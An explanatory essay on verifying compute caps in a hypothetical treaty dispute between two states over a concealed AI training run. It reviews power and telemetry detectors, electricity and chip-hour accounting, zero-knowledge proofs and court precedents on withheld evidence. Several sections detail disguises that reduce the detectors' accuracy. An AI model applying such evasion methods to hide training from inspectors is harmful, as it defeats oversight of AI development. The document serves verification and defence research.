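*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that distinguishes training from other work using nine standard readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, which each chip reports once a second. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, detecting 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of the others. At that rate, an honest cluster that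 ran 10,000 non-training jobs would produce about 300 false alarms. When the researchers disguised training in ways the classifier had not seen, it detected at least 90 percent in 15 of 20 families of disguise. In the hardest cases, its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

These results assume that the readings are genuine. Software under the operator's control collects them, and Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the operator could invent the readings or replay a recording of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari accept this. When the operator owns its hardware, their method needs protected chips that prevent such tampering. Without those chips, State B's telemetry is not an independent check on State B's other records.

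### Sensors outside the chips

An inspector's own sensor removes that weakness. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it would probably be difficult to classify computing work from power readings if a state was trying to hide the work. Several experiments in 2026 gave better results than this suggests, but they used very little hardware.

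Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier using only the current distinguished training, answering questions and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not seen. The most recognizable part of training was the optimizer's update, which causes a short dip in power.

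They then tried four disguises, which reduced the operator's training speed by 28 to 69 percent. They tested each disguise against a classifier that had seen only the other three. For three of the disguises, the classifier caught at least 99 percent of the training. The fourth mixed small updates to a few added weights with a lot of ordinary question answering, and detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the optimizer's dip raised detection to at least 98 percent.

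*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged anything else. It needed no examples of cheating, so a state could not defeat it merely by inventing an unanticipated disguise. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training. In a continuous test on one chip, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. On 20,000 chips, the same rate would mean more than 50,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need some way to combine the signals before acting on them.

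Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether AI training can be detected from the power draw of a whole building. In a large run, thousands of chips compute and then pause together to exchange updates, roughly once a second, so the building's power draw pulses. The researchers simulated this pulse and wrote software to track it as it sped up and slowed down. Over five-minute periods, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of periods without training. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each step. It hid the training in 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but the software still detected 87 percent of these runs within a day. In a test on a small model, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same loss by 93 percent.

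Traffic on the network between the machines rises and falls in the same way, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests classifying the machines' work from measurements at network switches. There are no published accuracy figures for this method. Traffic leaving the building could provide a simpler check, because answering millions of users sends out a steady flow of text, and a telecom carrier may have its own count of that traffic.

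These sensors can help with a finished run only if somebody installed them before it began. The pulse detector needs at least two readings a second, but an ordinary electricity meter records one every 15 minutes. For State B's 2027 run, the electricity supplier can probably say only how much energy the building used.

### The electricity bill

At six operations per parameter per token, State B's declaration comes to 8.4 × 10^25 operations and State A's allegation to 1.68 × 10^26. If each of the 20,000 chips runs at 40 percent of its maximum of 10^15 operations a second, the cluster performs 8 × 10^18 operations a second.

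| | State B's declaration | State A's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 35 trillion | 70 trillion |
| Operations | 8.4 × 10^25 | 1.68 × 10^26 |
| Time on 20,000 chips | 122 days | 243 days |
| Energy at 28 megawatts | 82 gigawatt-hours | 163 gigawatt-hours |

The 28-megawatt figure is a reasonable assumption. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that an Nvidia H100 chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt, and that cooling adds between 30 and 110 percent. If cooling adds 40 percent, 20,000 chips draw 28 megawatts. Parshall uses 60 percent, which gives 32 megawatts.

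The energy estimates for the two accounts do not overlap, even with the uncertainty about cooling. Across Parshall's whole range, the declared run would use between 76 and 122 gigawatt-hours and the alleged run between 152 and 245. A bill for 163 gigawatt-hours would be well above the declared run's maximum, so State B would have to show what else used the power, for which there could be several innocent explanations.

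| Innocent explanation | Record that would test it | Who holds that record |
|---|---|---|
| The chips answered users' questions | Customer bills, counts of requests, outgoing traffic | Developer, customers, telecom carriers |
| The declared run was slow | Step times in the raw log; a supervised re-run to measure the cluster's speed | Developer; the tribunal's expert |
| Failed runs and experiments used the chips | Job schedule, leftover checkpoints, incident reports | Developer or cloud company |
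| The chips stood idle with the power on | Chip telemetry | Developer or cloud company |
| Cooling used more than usual | Separate meter on the cooling plant; weather records | Developer; weather service |
| Another company shared the meter | Leases and the other company's bills | Landlord, the other company |
| The meter read too high | Calibration certificate; the next meter up the line | Electricity supplier, grid operator |

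An expert can rule out some of these explanations with arithmetic. Cooling alone could explain a bill of 163 gigawatt-hours only if it added 180 percent to the servers' power use. Idle chips are also a poor explanation, because four idle months would account for perhaps a quarter of the excess. An idle Nvidia A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts in one set of measurements, while a fully loaded one draws about 370. A slow training run is a better explanation, because the cluster would only have to work at 20 percent of capacity instead of 40. An expert could test that by timing a few hundred steps on the same machines. The most plausible explanation is that the chips served users, and some of the records that could be used to test it are outside State B's control.

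Some training software computes intermediate results twice to save memory, which can add about a third to the operations without adding any tokens. A treaty has to specify whether repeated operations count toward the cap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a warning that such ambiguities create loopholes.

### What a normal bill leaves open

An electricity bill for 82 gigawatt-hours would be weaker evidence for State B than a bill for 163 would be against it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much secret computation a state could hide without raising its power use above an honest level. The answer depends on the energy per operation. On an A100, this ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the number format but also on the numbers being multiplied. Even with the format fixed, it varied by a factor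 of two.

A cheating operator can run its declared work using less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. In a test on a real chip, researchers matched the energy use of an honest run while hiding extra work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity. Their theoretical worst case was 116 percent. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work.

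State B's cluster could perform 2.1 × 10^26 operations in 122 days if every chip ran at its maximum. Forty-one percent of that is 8.6 × 10^25, slightly more than the entire declared run. On these figures, a normal electricity bill could not rule out the doubling that State A alleges.

In practice State B would find it much harder. The hidden work in the experiment used a low-precision format that the researchers do not consider viable for training a frontier model. If both halves of the alleged run used the same format as the declared work, the chips would have to sustain 80 percent of their maximum for four months. Baker and colleagues say training usually reaches around 50 percent. The calendar and the bill together are therefore much stronger evidence than the bill alone.

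Inspectors can also lower the bound from 116 percent to 34 percent by re-running the declared work and measuring its energy, and then to 6 percent if they can assume that the hidden work resembles real model layers and that the chips were never cold. Even the first reduction requires them to know the chips' clock speed, which nobody can yet read reliably from outside. State B's declaration is only 1.6 × 10^25 operations below the cap, and 6 percent of the cluster's capacity is about 1.2 × 10^25, so a power reading could show that State B had stayed within the limit only under the most favorable assumptions.

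### How results add up

Several imperfect checks can make a strong case if they fail for different reasons. The rule for combining them is

odds after the test = odds before × P(flag | false declaration) / P(flag | true declaration)

In an invented example, judges begin by seeing a 10 percent chance that State B's declaration is false, or odds of 1 to 9. A test flags 90 percent of false declarations and 5 percent of true ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 18, making them 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If a second test that is equally good and fully independent also flags the declaration, the odds are multiplied by 18 again, making them 36 to 1, or 97 percent.

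Now suppose both tests use readings from the same electricity meter. If the meter reads high, an honest state that fails the first test will probably fail the second too. Among the declarations that the first test flagged, the second might flag half of the honest ones and 95 percent of the false ones. The second flag then multiplies the odds that a declaration is false by only 1.9, which raises the probability from 67 to 79 percent. The probability would not rise at all if the second test always gave the same result as the first.

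The simulations of a building's power pulse show how large this effect can be. Under the best disguise, the software detected the training in 27 percent of five-minute periods on average. If the periods had been independent, almost no run would have gone undetected for a whole day, which has 288 of them, but 13 percent did. Some runs had a rhythm that suited the disguise, which made them hard to detect throughout the day.

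The greatest weakness of unsealed records is that one team can adjust them all to agree. Suppose State B's log agrees with its checkpoints, schedule, telemetry, restarts and internal messages. If these were five independent tests that each missed a false declaration 10 percent of the time, a false declaration would pass all five only once in 100,000 tries. But if a single team adjusted all the records, and such a team succeeds 80 percent of the time, a false declaration would usually pass all five tests, so five passes would give the judges little more evidence than one.

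Agreement among unsealed records can make them credible only to the extent that someone other than State B held some of them. A foreign supplier's electricity bill or a carrier's traffic count is stronger evidence than another dozen files from the developer. Re-running part of the training also counts as outside evidence, because State B cannot change the result of the computation by editing a file.

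If two of State B's own records contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, regardless of who held them. So State A's experts have good reason to compare even records they do not trust.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

All these comparisons begin with the records of a declared run. To test completeness, inspectors have to start from the machines and ask what each of them was doing. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The inspectors estimate how much computation the chips in a data center performed, subtract the work that the owner declared and the inspectors verified, and see whether the remainder is large enough to hide a violation. One approach uses chip-hours:

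chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip per hour × utilization)

At 40 percent utilization, State B's declared run accounts for 58 million chip-hours. If meters show that all 20,000 chips were active for 243 days, the total is 117 million chip-hours, and the declared run does not account for about half of them.

Choosing the utilization is difficult. If inspectors assume 40 percent and State B's software achieves 50, State B can finish its declared work early and use a fifth of the chip-hours in secret. Cautious inspectors will therefore assume a high figure. But if they assume 50 percent and an honest State B achieves 40, the declared run accounts for only 47 million of the 58 million chip-hours it used, and State B appears to be hiding a fifth of its computing. Baker and colleagues suggest using a figure that good engineers can reach in practice and helping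 the inspected state to reach it, perhaps with compensation, though rivals may be reluctant to improve each other's clusters.

The paper's two other approaches avoid that choice. Inspectors could estimate the number of operations from power readings, but the A100 measurements showed that such estimates have wide margins of error. Or they could check that each hour of activity has the physical signature of a verified job, as Kimpson's detector does for one chip. A state might still compress its declared work into fewer hours while keeping the same signature, but nobody has tested how feasible that is.

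State B could also inflate its declarations. It might explain the missing 58 million chip-hours by claiming to have answered the same questions many times. Inspectors would have to re-run a sample of the claimed work and look for duplicates. They could do this only if State B kept the inputs and outputs.

Baker and colleagues think that methods based on outside sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing. The invented treaty can tolerate less. An extra 19 percent of training would put State B over the cap, so measurements with errors of 20 percent could not clear State B. They could still support or refute State A's allegation of a doubled run.

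### Power use outside the declared sites

Compute accounting covers only data centers that the inspectors know about. Parshall examined whether the electricity grid could reveal hidden ones. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips would draw about 32 megawatts continuously, as much as 26,000 American homes, and satellites can readily find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts. To hide it, an operator might put the cluster behind the meter of a factory that used at least five times as much power. About fifty industrial sites in the United States are large enough, nearly all in well-documented industries such as steel, chemicals and oil refining.

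Small sites are harder to find. A cluster of 16 chips draws about 26 kilowatts, and State B would need 1,250 such clusters to match its declared one. Even so, each would use about 20 times as much electricity as a household and would run around the clock, while most businesses close at night. Among 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly steady load.

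Grid companies can also compare the power that leaves a substation with the total on customers' meters. BC Hydro, a utility in British Columbia, used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing power. Parshall estimates that their sites drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility eventually cut the annual theft by more than 80 percent.

These methods assume that the grid company wants to find the hidden load. Parshall had private evaders in mind, but State B may own the grid. A site with its own generators would not appear in the grid's records.

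### Malfunction or deceit

When records disagree, the tribunal still has to work out why. In Kimpson's experiment, for example, the same kind of error arose both with and without cheating. The detector in the experiment learns from a recording of declared work. In one test, the recording left out the periods when the chip was idle, as could happen if inspectors forgot to include them. The detector was then in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time, so anyone would have noticed the fault.

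In another test, idle periods were missing from the part of the recording used to define normal work for the detector, but present in the part used to set its alarm threshold. The threshold rose so far that the detector raised no alarms and missed all 188 hidden episodes. An inspector could make that mistake in good faith, and an operator could deliberately produce the same result by running a little training during the recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of declared work, the detector stopped catching one form of hidden training altogether.

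Inspectors can guard against this by running known training and checking that the alarm sounds. Such a test would have exposed the inspectors' mistake immediately. It would have missed the operator's trick, because the detector still caught more than 99.6 percent of undisguised training, so the test also has to include disguised training.

A tribunal can look for similar clues in State B's records. Suppose State B says that a programming mistake reset the token counter to zero after every restart. The missing tokens should then correspond to the restarts in the job schedule, and smaller runs that used the same software should have the same fault. Similarly, a meter that reads 5 percent high in January should also do so in June. A counter that failed only in the one run close to the cap would be more suspicious, as would a file in which every error favored State B.

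Hardware can also produce signals that look like cheating. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that an A100's power control produced a slow pulse whenever its load varied, and large batches of permitted question answering may produce a pulse similar to that of training. They suggest keeping a catalogue of known false signals for each facility, although an operator who knew the catalogue could adjust its training to match one of them.

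Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors respond to ambiguous findings in stages. They could ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific point, then demand more intrusive checks, and finally require a temporary shutdown of the cluster or impose partial penalties. This seems right, because an honest state with a broken counter can clear itself at an early stage. But the stages also give a dishonest state some time, so inspectors should secure copies of the relevant records before they ask for an explanation.

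### North Korea's plutonium declaration

The best-known case of physical evidence contradicting a state's records comes from nuclear inspection. In its first declaration of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained less than 100 grams.

Inspectors took samples from the equipment and waste at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate. Separating the plutonium removes the americium that has built up, so the amount in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples suggested that separation took place in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also differed in composition from the plutonium that North Korea had presented as its product.

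The agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden more waste. North Korea refused, and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May the UN Security Council called on it to reconsider and admit inspectors. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the plutonium program, but the agency never established how much plutonium North Korea had separated before the inspections.

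Inspectors could check North Korea's operating records against the decay of its plutonium, which happens at a fixed rate that North Korea could not change. Training records have no exact equivalent, because digital files do not decay at a known rate. The nearest substitutes are an outside supplier's energy meter readings and the calculations that turn one checkpoint into the next.

The samples also showed that the declaration was false without showing the true figure. A tribunal could face the same problem with State B. The electricity bill and the job schedule might prove that the cluster did far more computation than processing 35 trillion tokens would require, but State A would still have to show that the extra computation was part of the same training run.

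## Whether secret or withheld records can be tested

To show that the extra computation belonged to the declared run, State A's experts would want State B's checkpoints, training data and code. State B has good reasons to refuse. A checkpoint contains the model's weights, so a rival that received one for checking could use the model. The data and code would help State A train its next model.

Like State B's unsealed log, a state's refusal to disclose records is weak evidence on its own, because an honest state might refuse almost as readily as a dishonest one.

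### What a court can do about a refusal

Article 49 of the International Court of Justice's Statute lets the Court call on the agents representing each state to produce any document or supply any explanation. If a state refuses, the Court takes formal note of the refusal. The Statute sets no penalty for refusing and does not specify what the judges may infer from it.

The International Court of Justice used Article 49 in the Corfu Channel case. Albania argued that the British warships that entered the channel in October 1946 had come partly to spy on its coastal defenses. A British commander's report on those defenses mentioned naval orders known as XCU, and the Court asked to see them. Britain's agent pleaded naval secrecy, and British witnesses declined to answer questions about the orders. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the Court said it could not draw from this refusal "any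 conclusions differing from those to which the actual events gave rise".

The ships' conduct supported Britain's case. They had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position, and they did not open fire even after two of them struck mines. The Court held that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty, so withholding the orders did not hurt Britain. A court that treated State B's checkpoints in the same way would decide the case on the electricity bill and any other evidence, and would not count the refusal against State B.

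### When one state controls the territory

The judges were more willing to make inferences about whether Albania had known of the mines. Britain could not gather evidence on the Albanian coast, and the Court said that a state in this position should have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

The Court held that Albania's control of its waters did not make it responsible or shift the burden of proof, and that the inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. But it said that a state may have to explain what happened on its territory, and cannot avoid a request to do so by pleading ignorance.

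Two sets of facts persuaded the judges. First, Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired on passing ships. When the British navy swept the mines, Albania protested about the sweep but not about the minelaying, and it did not investigate. Second, the minelayers had needed at least two hours and had done some of the work about 500 meters from the shore. The Court's experts concluded that a normal lookout must have noticed them.

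The Court inferred that Albania knew about the minelaying, but it did not accept Britain's further claim that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help. A witness had seen mines loaded onto the ships, which the judges found insufficient for such a grave charge. Judge Zoričić thought even the finding on knowledge went too far, because nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather at the time.

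State A is in much the same position as Britain was, because State B controls the data center and the land around it. State A could ask the judges to rely on indirect evidence such as chip deliveries, power readings and satellite images. Under this precedent, though, State B would not have to prove its innocence just because it controls the site.

### The blacked-out defense papers

In its genocide case against Serbia, Bosnia asked for the full records of the Supreme Defence Council, which directed the army in Belgrade, because they might show how far Serbia controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. Serbia had blacked out parts of the records as military secrets. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had received fuller copies on the condition that parts of them stay confidential.

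Bosnia twice asked the International Court of Justice for unedited copies. It also argued that Serbia's refusal should reverse the burden of proof on whether Serbia was responsible for the killers' acts. The Court (2007) declined both requests and observed that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the tribunal's public records. It stated no inference from the missing passages, saying only that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions. It found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica and to punish those responsible.

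The Court never ordered Serbia to produce the papers, so it had no refusal to note under Article 49. Its vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, objected in a dissent that the Court had failed to use its power to act. According to IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*, he thought it "a reasonable expectation" that the papers would have shed light on the central questions.

The Court's reason for refusing would be weaker in a dispute over AI training, because no other tribunal would have collected an archive for State A to use. Still, both cases suggest that State A is unlikely to win merely because State B withholds records. In each, the judges relied on the evidence they had and stated no inference from the missing material.

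### Yalçınkaya and the ByLock server

Secrecy is harder to defend when the hidden record is the main evidence against somebody. Turkish courts convicted Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, of belonging to the armed terrorist organization that the government blames for the coup attempt of July 2016. He told the police he had never heard of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, but the courts relied mainly on a finding that he had used it, and they held that only members of the organization used it.

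Türkiye's intelligence service supplied the evidence. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the service gained access to ByLock's main server, in Lithuania, in early 2016, under a law that required no independent authorization. Police arrested Yalçınkaya that September. Prosecutors received the raw data only in December, when a court ordered its examination.

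Yalçınkaya could read officials' reports on the data but never the data itself. He asked for an independent examination, and the Turkish courts did not respond to his request. Details of his alleged messages and contacts were added to the case file only after his conviction became final.

The government told the European Court that database software had created the server file automatically, and that the intelligence service had hashed it before handing it over. Two experts had then copied the disk on camera in front of a judge. The government also argued that releasing the raw data would have exposed more than 100,000 other users.

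The judges did not think these precautions answered Yalçınkaya's objection. A hash taken at the handover could reveal later changes to the data, but he wanted to know whether anyone had changed them in the months before. State A could make the same objection to a log that State B first hashed in 2029.

Other records supported part of the case. Phone companies' connection records agreed with the server data, and the European Court found no sufficient reason to reject the finding that Yalçınkaya had used ByLock. But prosecutors also relied on the server data to show that only members of the organization used the app. The phone records could not confirm that, and people had downloaded the app more than 100,000 times from Google's public store.

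The Court accepted that Türkiye may have had legitimate reasons to keep the raw data secret, and that a defendant has no absolute right to see everything, but it held that the Turkish courts had to make up for the disadvantage to the defense. They had never explained why he could not have the data, and they had left several of his objections unanswered, including one about inconsistencies between the official lists of users. The judges said that when the defense cannot test evidence directly, the trial courts must give its integrity and reliability "the most searching scrutiny".

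The European Court of Human Rights ruled by 16 votes to 1 that Yalçınkaya's trial was unfair, according to its *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023). It did not find that the messaging-app data were false, or that Türkiye should have released all of them. Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025) reports that the Court later reached the same conclusion for 239 other people. A court in Kayseri nevertheless reaffirmed Yalçınkaya's conviction, according to the campaign group The Arrested Lawyers Initiative.

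The judgment protects individuals on trial, and the International Court of Justice would not have to follow it in a dispute between states. Its reasoning still applies fairly well there, because that court must also give both sides a fair hearing. Suppose State A's spies copied State B's logs and State A showed the judges only an analyst's report. State B could ask what the spies did with the files before anyone hashed them, and it would at least have its own originals to compare.

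If State B relied on a secret log, State A would be worse off because it would have nothing to compare. On the European Court's reasoning, a tribunal could still keep the log secret, but it would have to give reasons, answer State A's specific objections, and either order an independent examination or explain why one was unnecessary.

### A closed evaluation room

An independent expert who has seen the weights may leak them or come under pressure from a government. Cankaya's closed evaluation room instead uses air-gapped machines, which have no connection to any outside network. State B brings in the records that match the hashes State A has picked, and the machines check and re-run them.

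The re-runs need fast chips, which are too complicated for either state to inspect fully. Cankaya therefore relies on much simpler devices for security. These do the hashing, compare the results and control what leaves the room. A fast chip with a hidden flaw might read State B's weights but would have no channel for sending them out. The plan also includes monitoring the air gaps with sensors and wiping the machines' memory.

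Only answers in a format both states have agreed on leave the room. If each check can produce only "match" or "no match", 300 checks can reveal at most 300 bits. State B's weights take up 6.4 trillion bits, so State A could not reconstruct the model from the answers. A written report would be more useful to the judges, but it would also make stolen information easier to hide.

The method is weakest when a check fails. Cankaya wants the states to agree in advance on the steps for investigating a failure, but each step would disclose more information. An honest state with a faulty disk might have to choose between giving up secrets and looking guilty.

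In a discouraging precedent from arms control, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked from 1996 to 2002 on equipment that would measure plutonium from warheads and show inspectors only a green or red light. They built prototypes but never put the system into use. Cankaya's room would have to check something much more complicated, and so far it is only a design. Cankaya aims for the whole verification system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

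### Proving a computation without showing it

Cankaya would replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

For example, Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince Ben, who is color-blind, that they differ. Ben holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color she could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers Ben is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

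To prove that a computation was done correctly, software turns it into a large set of small equations, called constraints, that only a correct result satisfies. State B uses the secret numbers to produce a short proof that the numbers satisfy the constraints and match a hash State A holds. State A can check the proof without seeing the numbers.

Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a training run this way would multiply the computation by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), argue that a different design would add only 2 to 10 percent to the developer's training costs.

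Before the run, the developer publishes a hash covering the data, the starting weights and a secret description of the training step. An auditor picks random passages from the data, and the developer proves that it carried out one complete step on them as described.

During the training run, the developer's chips hash six sets of intermediate numbers in each layer of the model at every step. Network taps separately hash the traffic between machines, so the developer cannot simply invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never took place.

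To request a check, the auditor picks a step and some random positions in its results. The developer repeats that step on its own chips and feeds the numbers privately into a public checking program. The program confirms that the numbers match the earlier hashes and that each sampled result follows from its inputs, including the way the chip rounded. It outputs a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

Most of the reduction in computation comes from sampling. Fully checking one large matrix multiplication would take about 5 × 10^13 constraints, so the program checks 4,605 randomly chosen results instead. If 1 percent of the results are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, that chance is 63 percent.

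The design can also enforce a cap on training. Each proof carries a public running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t, with F(t) ≤ 10^26

State A would see the total without learning how the model works. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also consider a developer that trains on more data than it committed to. If State B used twice as much, as State A alleges, about half of its training steps would contain undeclared data. Seven random checks of the inputs would detect undeclared data more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers estimate that checking compliance with a compute cap would cost $15,000 to $25,000 per run.

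### What the researchers have measured

Most of the figures are estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost the same size as State B's model.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training repeatable to the last bit | 1.6 to 8.2 percent more time | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with 8 chips |
| Hashing the intermediate numbers | 0.5 to 1.5 percent | Estimate |
| Proving one sampled operation | 20 seconds on 1,024 chips, about $12 | Estimate |
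| Proving one complete training step | 7 hours on 1,024 chips, about $14,000 | Estimate |
| A broad mix of checks on a $100 million run | About $326,000 | Estimate |

The measured slowdown grew with the length of the text passages, from 1.6 percent at 2,048 tokens to 8.2 percent at 8,192. These figures cover only one way of dividing the work among chips. Large developers often split each layer across the chips in a server as well. The repeatable settings for that arrangement cut communication speed by 64 or 89 percent in tests, though the researchers think custom software could avoid most of the loss.

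The paper lists 13 open problems. The most serious is that nobody has produced such a proof for the backward pass of a complete language model in the chips' own arithmetic. The researchers' first target is a model with a million parameters, and State B's model has 400,000 times as many. If the attempt ran into a fundamental obstacle, they would have to redesign the whole protocol.

They also need a reliable way to match the bytes on a network cable to the numbers inside the model. The taps cannot capture traffic within a server, and the design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many of the largest now do. The researchers also expect hardware faults to cause between 100 and 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size, and a cheating developer might disguise changes as errors.

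It is estimated that a proof of concept would take about three years, or until mid-2029. That is too late for State B's run in 2027, and the method can't be applied afterwards to a run that lacks the hashes and taps. For later runs, its advantage over re-execution would be that a tribunal could check a stored proof ten years later without the original chips, provided the cryptography was still unbroken or a reliable timestamp showed that the proof was made before it was broken.

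### Relying on a record no judge has seen

Judges already accept results from material they could not examine themselves. In the Ayyash case, they relied on analysts to search the phone records of a whole country. A judge would learn nothing from looking at 400 billion weights, so it may not matter much that the weights stay hidden.

The judges need grounds for trusting the method. State A's engineers could study the checking program, choose the samples and try the system on runs they know to be genuine or falsified. The tribunal could then hear how often the system made mistakes. Yalçınkaya had no comparable opportunity, because the Turkish courts never had anyone independent examine the raw data.

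One objection to relying on hidden records is that a sealed test covers only what someone thought to check. A lawyer who reads a log may notice an odd job name or an unexplained gap and follow it up. The European Court of Human Rights similarly said that the withheld ByLock material might have helped Yalçınkaya challenge the material's completeness or clear his name. A programming error could also affect every sample in the same way, in which case 300 passes would be no more reassuring than one. Judges also have to give reasons, which is difficult if all they know is that a machine returned a match.

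The case for accepting the result seems stronger when the question is narrow. If both states had tested the system beforehand, a tribunal could reasonably rely on the result to decide whether sampled parts of the declared run were genuine. It should be much more reluctant to infer that State B ran nothing else, because only someone with access to the records could follow the leads needed to check that.

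A mistake would also be harder for State A to correct than for State B. If the system wrongly reported a mismatch, State B could open the record and show the judges what had happened. State A would have no record to open if the system wrongly reported a match, so the tribunal should let State A challenge the method thoroughly before the first check.
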